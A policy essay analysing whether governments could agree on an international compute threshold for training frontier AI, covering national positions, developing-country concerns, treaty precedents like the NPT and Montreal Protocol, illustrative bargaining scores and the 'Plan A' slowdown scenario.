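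Britain has gone furthest in this direction. Earlier in 2026, before Andy Burnham became prime minister, AI was not a priority for him or his team, according to Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*. On 30 November Burnham warned that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control. He wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

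- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The day before, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute had told Burnham that nobody yet knows how to make a model always behave as its developers want (Faisal 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Burnham also said that AI tools appeared to have helped in a recent attack on the government's welfare department.

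The announcement contains no compute figure and no ban. Its second and third aims resemble duties to report and to accept audits. These duties place little burden on Britain because the most advanced laboratory on its soil, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. If Britain had to set a threshold for them, it would probably want 10^25 FLOP or lower, since 10^26 would miss many of the models that worry its institute. It is much less clear whether Britain would support a ceiling. A rule that humans must always keep control could justify one, but so far Burnham has asked for standards and checks.

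India has taken a similar position on oversight. At the G20 in November 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed a global compact on AI based on human oversight, safety by design and transparency, according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. He did not mention compute either. India objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it bound weaker states more tightly than stronger ones. A ceiling of 10^26 might appeal to India because, for now, it would bind the stronger states more tightly, but India would probably resist any ceiling that its own developers expected to reach soon.

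South Korea's government draws a different conclusion from similar fears. Bae wrote in September that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without could become "far wider than it is today", and he wants South Korea to be one of the countries that have it. A government that has ordered a new computing cluster has more to lose from a strict limit than one that mainly tests other people's models.

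### What could they offer or withhold?

Several of these countries and their neighbours supply things the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other equipment and chemicals. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, make most of the high-bandwidth memory inside AI chips. The Gulf states have cheap energy and room for large data centres. The EU can keep models out of its rich market.

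Cutting off supplies would work slowly. The American chips in the Abecassis count could already pass 10^26 FLOP in under three days if they were all used for one run, so for years an embargo on memory would not reduce the size of the leader's largest run. It could slow growth, so it is better suited to enforcing a high ceiling than to forcing a deep cut.

The suppliers also risk retaliation. American export rules cover many foreign products that contain American technology, including ASML's machines. South Korea's new project depends on Nvidia, and the Gulf companies need American licences for their chips. If South Korea withheld memory chips, the American company Micron would gain customers, and Samsung and SK Hynix would lose much of their income. Washington can also withhold finished models. When it cut off access to Fable this year, Manthorpe reports, AI thinkers outside the United States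 panicked and urged their governments to act.

Market access has a different weakness. The EU can block a model that a company wants to sell in Europe, but this gives it little control over a model that the company keeps for its own research. Burnham's warning about self-improvement applies most to these internal models.

All the states in the table except the UAE belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so the United States or China can block the Manchester Compact however many other members support it. In September every member backed an American-led approach that favours using existing regulators over creating new ones, although they still disagreed about oversight and safety (TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026)). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs American and Chinese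 support. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing Politico, also lists pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable as obstacles.

Britain could start with a smaller group of willing states, but a threshold that bound only those states would not restrain any of the training runs they fear. The group could still agree on how to count compute and test models, and offer the two leaders a finished method. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month. If the standards specify which models they cover, they will be the first sign of where Britain would set the threshold.

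## Do thresholds keep states far from the frontier dependent?

Most members of the United Nations, unlike France and South Korea, can't even plan a large training run, so a compute threshold might not restrict them at all when they sign. They would object to its later effects. A state that becomes able to train large models in 2035 would find a limit already in place, written by countries that were above it at the time. Though meant to make AI safer, the treaty would also protect those countries' companies from future competitors. Until 2035, the state would rent AI from these companies, and their governments could cut off its access.

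### Who makes this complaint?

No government appears to have argued that a compute threshold would keep states far from the frontier dependent, but developing countries have made that argument about AI rules in general. In July 2026, Uruguay spoke for China and the Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) warned that AI governance would fail if "shaped only by those who already possess the greatest technological capabilities". In May, the G77 had objected to "standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement".

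The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries risk "entrenching dependence on external AI solutions". The same month, the African digital policy group CIPESA (2026) published a joint civil society statement saying that AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development".

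The G77 mostly asked for money, training and technology on preferential terms, not for the freedom to build frontier models. This fits the 1,500 written submissions made before the Geneva meeting, in which governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most others put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Chatham House likewise finds that many developing countries care more about access to AI than about regulating it.

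Developing countries also differ in their interests. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) argues that unequal AI capabilities divide them. India, a G77 member, already trains models, but a Pacific island state may never want to.

### Where the chips are

The facts behind the complaint are well supported. The table's 2025 figures come from the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN panel of 40 experts. Its count of cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres where customers can rent computing, dates from October 2023 and comes from *Compute North vs. Compute South* by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins.

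| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Cloud regions with AI chips | 22 | 27 | 52 |
| Cloud regions with H100s | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues checked the six largest cloud providers and found AI chips in 30 countries, including only one in Africa, South Africa. They call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", those with older chips better suited to running models the "Compute South", and those with no public cloud AI computing the "Compute Desert". Most of the world is in the last group. Their count leaves out private clusters and Google's own AI chips, and it doesn't measure how many chips each country has. A later Oxford count, described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found AI chips in 33 countries,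 24 of which could train models.

A government can send inspectors to a data centre on its own soil but has trouble enforcing its laws on servers abroad. If states enforced a treaty threshold through data centres, most would have nothing to inspect.

States far from the frontier have also had little part in writing AI rules. In 2024, a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. The sample left out the UN's own initiatives, in which every member state has a seat, so the figure exaggerates the exclusion. But the main rules on frontier models have come from the EU, the US federal government and a few American states, and no UN body has produced a binding one.

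### Would a threshold stop late builders?

The distant state in the worked example plans a run of 10^22 FLOP. If its runs grow 2.5-fold a year, they will reach 10^24 FLOP in five years, 10^25 in seven and a half and 10^26 in ten. A ceiling at any of these levels would bind the leader long before it bound the distant state, which would be catching up in the meantime. The complaint that thresholds keep distant states dependent is therefore mistaken about a ceiling that applies equally to every state and has no exemptions, but right about a ceiling that lets the leader keep its old models and about a licensing system in which the leaders judge later applicants.

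A threshold may also affect states far from the frontier much sooner than the training figures suggest. A university with 16 H100s could pass the MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days. If it added a seventeenth chip to the cluster, it would have to move the cluster to a monitored site. Under these rules, a laboratory in Nairobi would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors for work far from the frontier. This burden comes from enforcement, and a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP with light monitoring would spare such a laboratory entirely.

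Most countries could afford a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $2 million if an H100 rents for $3 an hour. A state far from the frontier would probably find it harder to hire people who know how to train a large model, or to find enough text in its own languages.

Better methods should bring the frontier closer. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year while the distant state's runs grow 2.5-fold, it could match today's 10^25 FLOP model in about three and a half years instead of seven and a half. But the same progress would give the treaty's members a reason to lower the threshold. If they lowered it threefold a year, starting from 10^25, it would fall to about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP in those three and a half years, which is exactly where the distant state's runs would then be:

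10^25 ÷ 3^3.43 ≈ 10^22 × 2.5^3.43 ≈ 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Revisions would lower the threshold as a lagging state approached it. The state could build a model as good as the best one the treaty originally allowed, but no better. That may be the right outcome if better models are dangerous, but a state that signed because the threshold seemed far away would still feel cheated, especially if it had no vote on the revisions.

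### What distant states gain and lose as users

Defenders of a threshold point out that these countries would also suffer from an AI disaster. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) addresses developing countries directly about such risks. The UN panel judges them disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because they have fewer resources to withstand it. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data, and their safeguards may miss local forms of crime, such as scams that use East African mobile money.

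A training threshold would do very little about scams, which criminals can run with models far below any proposed ceiling. It is more relevant to rarer and larger dangers. The forum post *Will AI resilience protect developing nations?* warns that insurgents in a conflict zone could get hold of a powerful model that a company released carelessly, and that poor states would probably be unable to build defences in time.

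Like the smaller builder, a distant state that worries little about catastrophe scores higher on the invented points scale as the ceiling falls, with 0 at 10^26, 0.75 at 10^25 and 2 at 10^24. But these scores leave out its losses as a customer. A ceiling of 10^24 makes the leader's next model, which the distant state would have paid to use, 300 times smaller. If the state loses half a point for each tenfold cut in the size of the best model it can buy, its score at 10^24 falls from 2 to 0.75. If it loses a full point for each cut, its score is −0.5 and it should refuse. A poor country with no wish to build a large model could therefore oppose a low ceiling because it wants to buy access to one.

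How much a state far from the frontier loses under a threshold depends on what it needs AI for. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. An image model of this kind needs at most a thousandth of the compute allowed by the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft, and the UN panel credits much of the benefit to an existing network of clinics that followed up with patients. No threshold would restrict such uses. Defending a bank or a power grid is different, because a defender with a small model is at a serious disadvantage if attackers have a frontier model. This is why South Korea wants a frontier model of its own.

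### Would open models survive the treaty?

A country that downloads an open-weight model can keep its data at home, and nobody can revoke its access. The chips needed to run one copy of a trillion-parameter model cost about $400,000 at 2025 prices, which a single ministry could afford, though a public service would need many copies. The country would still depend on foreign chips.

It could also adapt the model with little compute. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a day's work for 16 H100s. Training it on a hundred billion tokens, perhaps enough to teach it a new language thoroughly, would take 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which the MIRI draft allows only with approval. Few African languages have that much text online, so the shortage of text would probably be a bigger obstacle than the approval rule.

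A treaty could not recall published copies of a model, but it could cut off the supply of new models. Apertus, for example, is a Swiss model whose weights, data and training methods are all public. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2026) cites it as an example of AI as a public good. Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A successor trained with the same amount of compute would be allowed under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP but not under one of 10^24.

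Licensing could do more damage to open models than a moderate ceiling. The UN panel finds that developers of open-weight models can do almost nothing to prevent misuse, since anyone can train the safeguards away. A cautious licensing body might therefore approve a model for sale but refuse to let its developer publish the weights. States far from the frontier would then have only models that someone else could switch off. Washington has already held back Anthropic's Fable 5. Tanner and colleagues report that many partners in an American technology initiative then wanted assurances that they would keep access to American models.

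The supply of open models may shrink even without a treaty. Chinese companies publish most of the best open models, and some have begun to release them in stages. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), the economist Alicia García Herrero points out that companies can't charge much for a model that anyone can download, so these companies may not earn enough to keep competing. A state far from the frontier that relies on open models therefore depends on a few Chinese firms continuing to release them for free.

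### The peaceful nuclear promise

Article IV of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to answer a similar complaint. It recognised every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members that were able to share equipment, materials and knowledge agreed to do so, with particular regard for developing countries. In return, states without the bomb agreed not to build one and to accept inspections.

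Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set no amounts or deadlines for sharing civil nuclear technology. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. The group was now deciding what the treaty's non-nuclear members could buy, although they had kept their side of the bargain. Iran and the United States have argued for two decades over whether Article IV includes a right to enrich uranium. In 2008 the group opened civil nuclear trade to India, which had never joined the treaty.

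Developing countries did get help from the International Atomic Energy Agency with radiotherapy, crop breeding and pest control. Few got nuclear power, mainly because reactors are expensive and too large for small grids. Africa's only nuclear power station, in South Africa, started up in 1984, seven years before the country joined the treaty.

An AI treaty could repeat this with chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that a state be allowed to import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified its regulation of frontier AI. The agency would also promote research and share benefits. Fewer than a third of developing countries have even a national AI strategy, so many would struggle to qualify, and exporters would again control what everyone wanted. Certification would at least give poor states a clear route to chips, which they lack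 today.

### Ten extra years and a fund

The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Their use could rise in that time, but not above that limit. Americans were then using more than a kilogram each.

China and India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because they expected to need far more refrigerators, and foreign companies would own the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 the parties added a fund to cover the extra cost of switching, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Developing and industrial countries got equal numbers of seats on its board, and a contested vote needed a majority in both groups. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Eventually every UN member ratified the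 protocol, and developing countries agreed to end nearly all use of CFCs, the best known of the chemicals, by 2010. Compliance was imperfect, as scientists later detected new CFC emissions and traced a large share of them to eastern China.

The money was specific and its recipients helped to control it, which probably explains much of why the protocol did better than Article IV. But China and India also had leverage. If both had increased their use to the 0.3 kilogram limit, they would have used about half as much as the whole world did in 1986, so the treaty would have failed without them. States far from the AI frontier have no such leverage. All the countries outside the United States and China together have a tenth of the compute in the largest clusters, and a frontier developer will be hardly affected if a country like Malawi stays out. The exceptions are states with cheap power and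 land, which could host data centres for companies that want to escape the treaty.

A grace period would also work differently for AI than it did for ozone-depleting chemicals. The ozone layer could tolerate a decade of modest use by late developers because each fridge did little damage. A single training run might be dangerous, so letting latecomers exceed a safety ceiling would defeat the ceiling's purpose. Foreign companies would move their runs to the exempt countries. A grace period for paperwork and fees would be much safer.

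### Competing for their support

States far from the frontier can already get help from several sources without accepting any limit on training. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the organization will promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African members, though some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought there were few.

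Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, regional cooperation centres and an AI weather-warning system for 30 nations, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The training comes to about seven places a year for each G77 country. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, says little is known about the Shanghai body's funding, and thinks it has so far served to group together help that China was already giving. She also thinks states join more for the chance to get AI capabilities than for the body's rules. China may gain more influence from its open models than from the organization.

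The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that works to secure supplies of chips and minerals. In July it advertised three grants of between $1 million and $50 million, beginning with a shipping project in Panama. Kazakhstan joined both groups this summer, so a state can evidently belong to both.

The UN's offer is larger but still mostly a plan. In February, Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries (UN News, 2026), which is less than South Korea intends to spend on one project.

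## Which trades could bring the groups to one threshold?

A treaty would have to offer states far from the frontier more than the help they can already get. In the four-state example, a leader that worries little about catastrophe would refuse every ceiling. Moving the threshold helps one group at the expense of another, so negotiators would probably have to trade other things too, such as extra time, access to models or an expiry date.

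### A low reporting line and a higher licensing line

The mildest package would have developers report runs above a low threshold, say 10^24 FLOP, and apply for a licence above a higher one, say 10^26. In the example, three states would file reports and only the leader would wait for approval. If the treaty began with reporting alone, each state's score would be the value it puts on seeing the others' declarations, minus 0.25 points for monitoring. All four would sign if each put that value above 0.25.

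The reports would also help the states negotiate the threshold for licensing, which is harder to agree on. They would show how much compute a given ability now takes and how many runs stop just short of 10^26, making it harder for a state to bluff about its plans. The leader and follower would then be arguing from the same figures, though they would still disagree about where licensing should start. In the earlier example, the leader preferred 10^25 and the follower 10^26.

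Many developers already report under European or Californian law, so this package is easier to start at home. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August that the United States would be more likely to get a deal with China if it had already put a good version into effect domestically. The package's weakness is that it doesn't require anyone to train a smaller model, and governments might go no further.

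### The same ceiling on different dates

Treaties often give weaker members longer to comply, as the Montreal Protocol did, but in the four-state example the leader needs more time. Suppose all four states accept a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP for four years, but the leader may continue its runs of 3 × 10^26 for the first part of that period. The follower must immediately cut its runs to a third of their size, so the leader's advantage in run size grows from tenfold to thirtyfold until the exemption ends and the two become level.

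| Points per year | While the leader is exempt | Once the ceiling binds both |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, much worry | 1.25 | −1.75 |
| Follower, much worry | −1.25 | 3.25 |

Averaged over the four years, the leader scores above zero if its exemption lasts more than 28 months, and the follower scores above zero if the exemption lasts less than about 35. At 30 months the leader scores 0.13 and the follower 0.44. The smaller builder and the distant state gain from the others' cuts without having to change their own plans, so all four would sign. The very worried leader had refused the same ceiling when it applied to everyone at once.

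This result depends on how much the two governments fear each other's models. The table assumes that each values a tenfold cut in another state's run at two points. At 1.5 points, only one length of exemption works, and below that none does. Giving the extra time to the follower instead would lower the leader's score to −3.25 a year during that period, so the leader would refuse.

The follower would make its concession first and have to trust the leader to come down to the same threshold two and a half years later. By then the leader may have used its large runs to build a model that makes further large runs unnecessary. China had a similar suspicion about the test ban's signatories in 1963. The follower would keep its chips, so it could threaten to resume larger runs as soon as the leader missed its deadline. Nothing would protect either country, or anyone else, from the models the leader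 trained in the meantime.

### Access and matched safety research

A leader could also offer other states the use of its models or computing power in return for restraint. This offer appeals most to distant states, although the leader could still cut them off. It does little for the leader, which has to pay for the access and is often the state that refuses to sign.

Every group could benefit from matched safety research, in which each state's developers spend the same share of their compute on making AI safer and publish the results. Under the earlier example's treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and an exemption for existing models, each of the three builders gives up only a year of growth. Suppose all four governments worry little about catastrophe, and the distant state loses a full point for each tenfold cut in the best model it can buy. The last column adds safety research worth 0.3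 points to each state.

| State, little worry | Ceiling with old models exempt | With matched safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| Follower | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| Smaller builder | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| Distant state | −0.05 | 0.25 |

All four sign if the deal includes the research, but narrowly refuse without it. In that case, the growth the builders give up cancels out what they gain from the others' restraint, so the cost of monitoring is enough to make them refuse.

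The weakest assumption is that the safety research is worth 0.3 points. A government that worries little about catastrophe may see little value in it, unless the research also makes models more reliable and easier to sell. If the research were worth 0.2 points, the three builders would refuse again. Reducing the loss from monitoring could make up the difference. If that loss were 0.1 points instead of 0.25, research worth slightly more than 0.1 would be enough.

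If both states gave the same share of their compute to safety research, the leader would contribute most of the research, because its share would be about ten times as large as the follower's. The leader would also give away some of its advantage, since methods that make a model follow instructions reliably tend to make it more useful too. Gan found that verified safety research made a pause last longer, but the two countries in his study contributed equal amounts.

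### Ceilings that fall or rise

A ceiling that starts high and later falls lets the leader finish its planned runs and gives companies time to adjust. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) has two thresholds and acknowledges that both will need to fall as methods improve.

The treaty would need a schedule for lowering its compute ceiling, and nobody knows how fast the ceiling should fall. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have to be about 10^25 at the low estimate and about 3 × 10^22 at the high one. The distant state's own runs, if they grew 2.5-fold a year, would by then be twice the lower ceiling. A fixed schedule could therefore turn out far too loose, or strict enough to stop states that nobody was worried about. If members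 voted on each reduction instead, the state with the newest data centres would have good reason to block it.

A ceiling could instead start low and rise as developers pass safety tests, which would give companies a commercial reason to work on safety. But a gradual rise would be bad for the leader. Suppose the ceiling starts at 10^24 FLOP and rises tenfold a year, while the four states' plans stay the same. A very worried leader scores 0.25 in the first year, then −1.75, −1.25 and −0.25 in the next three, an average of −0.75. It would sign a permanent ceiling of 10^24 but not this one, because the ceiling would stop restricting the smaller builder, and then the follower, while it still restricted the leader. Raising each state's limit in proportion to its planned runs would solve this problem for the leader, but the follower would call it a freeze.

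### When should the limit end?

Relaxing a limit also requires someone to decide that doing so is safe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at how earlier treaties ended, including the Washington Naval Treaty, START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None specified when the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a single state could leave.

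Finke judges possible conditions for raising a compute limit by four criteria, listed here in order of importance:

- Accuracy: the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies try to game it.
- Sovereignty: governments keep a way out if they change their minds.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
- Precedent: a similar condition has worked in an earlier treaty.

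| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
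| Conditions agreed later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress in safety does best on the criterion that Finke considers most important, but nobody has a good way to measure that progress. A council of experts could judge it, though governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter. Governments could instead ask for a specific result, such as a capable model that well-paid testers cannot trick into giving harmful answers.

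Finke therefore recommends that the limit run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which states studied damage to the ozone layer before they agreed on cuts, but Finke would impose the limit from the start.

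A fixed expiry date makes signing easier, because states in Fearon's model hold out less over terms that won't last long. The leader also knows that its sacrifice will end. But Finke points out that developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the time preparing, and that lobbyists can organise around the date. If chip capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, developers could start training runs almost 100 times larger on the day a five-year limit expired than on the day it began.

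The recommendation also favours whichever government is keenest to end the limit. If every member must agree to both the new conditions and the extension, a leading state with few worries can refuse both and wait for the limit to expire. Finke suggests that the agreement of some members could be enough to move to the next phase, but the leading state would presumably insist on being one of them.

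### Agreeing in advance how to leave

Finke's proposal would let a state withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice. The event Finke mainly has in mind is a country outside the treaty starting to build a large data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

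Earlier treaties show why withdrawal terms matter. The naval treaty required two years' notice, which gave the other navies time to plan when Japan withdrew. The United States left a treaty on missile defences in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states, and Russia had no formal way to dispute that justification. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise it.

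A treaty could set much stricter terms for withdrawal. The MIRI draft would make a departing state give up its large chip clusters, and under Article XV of an earlier version, the remaining members could still act against that state if they had credible evidence that it was working on superintelligence. Such terms reassure those who stay but make a hesitant government less likely to join. They are also hard to enforce against a great power, which could keep its chips. The leader and the follower would probably accept only terms they could tolerate if they were the ones leaving.

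### Plan A

In July, the AI Futures Project combined several of these trades in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. The project wants the two countries to agree to a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026).

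Hamamoto (2026) summarises the scenario's timetable in *What Is AI 2040?*. The two countries reach an agreement in 2029 and stop all new training while they declare their chips and inspect each other's. Training resumes in 2030, and both countries raise a shared ceiling at the same rate until about 2035, when AI matches the top human experts and the countries pause again to work on safety. They begin a cautious move to superintelligence in 2040. The ceiling limits what models can do, so enforcing it would require testing models as well as counting FLOP.

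*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the writer Scott Alexander, who worked on parts of the scenario, explains that the slowdown does not last longer because treaties tend to collapse, hidden projects have more time to succeed, and better chips and methods eventually make dangerous training possible for a university.

Chip tracking would start with companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s. Within a year it would cover every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100s. Inspectors would then watch the chips in licensed data centres. Alexander says the project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips.

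By the scenario's figures, the missing 1.5% would equal about 4.2 million H100s, which could deliver some 10^28 FLOP in 90 days. If the chips used as much power as H100s, they would draw nearly six gigawatts, far too much to hide in one place, so a cheat would have to spread them across many sites and train across those sites. Alexander reports an estimate that a hidden project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Better methods for training across scattered sites would shorten that time.

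### Who pays for shared research?

The most controversial part of Plan A is that developers would publish nearly all their research, including training code and experimental results. Model weights and customers' data would stay private. Each government could see what the other's companies were doing and object to anything that looked dangerous.

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, welcomes the idea but notes that companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would willingly give up a large part of its lead over China. The researcher expects governments will have to settle for outside auditors who see the research but cannot publish all of it.

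A leader whose methods were three times as efficient as the follower's would lose another half point of relative position on the points scale by sharing them. This would make a leader that worried little even harder to persuade. A very worried leader might accept, since it would also see the follower's research and could spend less on inspections.

Kokotajlo treats the loss of the lead as one of the plan's aims. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says other companies and countries should be able to catch up, because it is dangerous for a few to control the strongest AI. He also thinks Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. If so, China already gets many American methods, and the United States would lose less by publishing its methods than the objection assumes. It would still lose the secrets it has kept, which are probably the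 most valuable.

Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for a share of the wealth, data centres on their territory and access to the models. They would have little say over decisions, so the offer addresses the complaint about access but not the one about who writes the rules.

The plan also tries to stop either country from racing ahead if the deal collapses. New American data centres would be built in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where their owners would destroy them rather than let the rival seize them. This would deal with the stockpile of chips that a fixed expiry date leaves behind. It would also expose a large part of each economy to the other country's decision to end the agreement.

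*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that governments would want to know how they would settle disputes before taking that risk. In one episode, a Chinese company makes a discovery that alarms American regulators, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree to ban it. The critique also doubts that China would feel weak enough to need such an intrusive deal. Kokotajlo replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China did catch up. The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%.

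### What delay does to the bargain

In Fearon's model, the deal is still available when one side stops holding out, but a compute treaty may not be. *The Closing Window*, published in August, lists 15 developments that would make it harder for governments to restrain AI later, and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse. These include better training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

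Delay would make monitoring more expensive, because chips would spread to more owners and dangerous models would need fewer chips. A government that holds out for a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, but would have accepted 10^24 as a last resort, could find that the lower ceiling has become too expensive to monitor.

Some of the trades would also stop working. An offer to retire old models, which is already hard to verify, would no longer be credible once one of those models was catastrophically dangerous. Inspectors would have to watch the small clusters that could run such a model. If AI systems could do AI research, inspectors could not rely on interviewing the few humans able to do it to enforce a ban on that research.

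On the other hand, delay could make governments more worried, especially after an accident, and in the examples the zone of agreement depends mostly on how worried they are. Waiting might therefore make leaders keener on a treaty but also make it harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* warns that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. It recommends steps that require little today, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few factories and developing tamper-proof monitoring. States could take these steps before agreeing on any threshold, and the steps would suit a treaty that began with reporting.

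### A number that wins signatures may be too high

The points scale gives a state some credit for every cut in another state's runs. But serious danger may begin at a particular level of ability, in which case a ceiling above that level would prevent very little of it. *The Closing Window* makes this argument about any regime that allows even one catastrophically dangerous model, since nobody could be sure of getting rid of the model afterwards.

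Suppose that a model able to automate AI research takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train when the treaty begins. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would already be too high to prevent its training, although that is the most familiar number in law and the follower would gladly sign it. The table shows how long each lower ceiling would keep such a model out of reach if training methods improve at the slowest and fastest rates in the range.

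| Ceiling (FLOP) | Compute needed falls 3-fold a year | Compute needed falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Too high from the start | Too high from the start |
| 10^25 | 18 months | 5 months |
| 10^24 | 3 years and 7 months | 11 months |

Negotiators who raise the ceiling to get a reluctant leading state to sign could easily produce a treaty that every member obeys but that doesn't reduce the danger. The treaty might even increase the danger if signing it made governments less cautious.

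Defenders of a modest first agreement reply that states can strengthen it later, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did within three years. But the United States and the Soviet Union took 19 years to get from SALT I to the deep cuts of START. With a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, the members in this example would have at most 18 months to strengthen theirs.

The treaty could lower the ceiling automatically unless the members agreed to stop the cut. A state that wanted to keep the higher ceiling would then have to persuade the others, instead of just refusing to vote for a cut. But governments would anticipate this and bargain as hard over the later ceilings as over the first.
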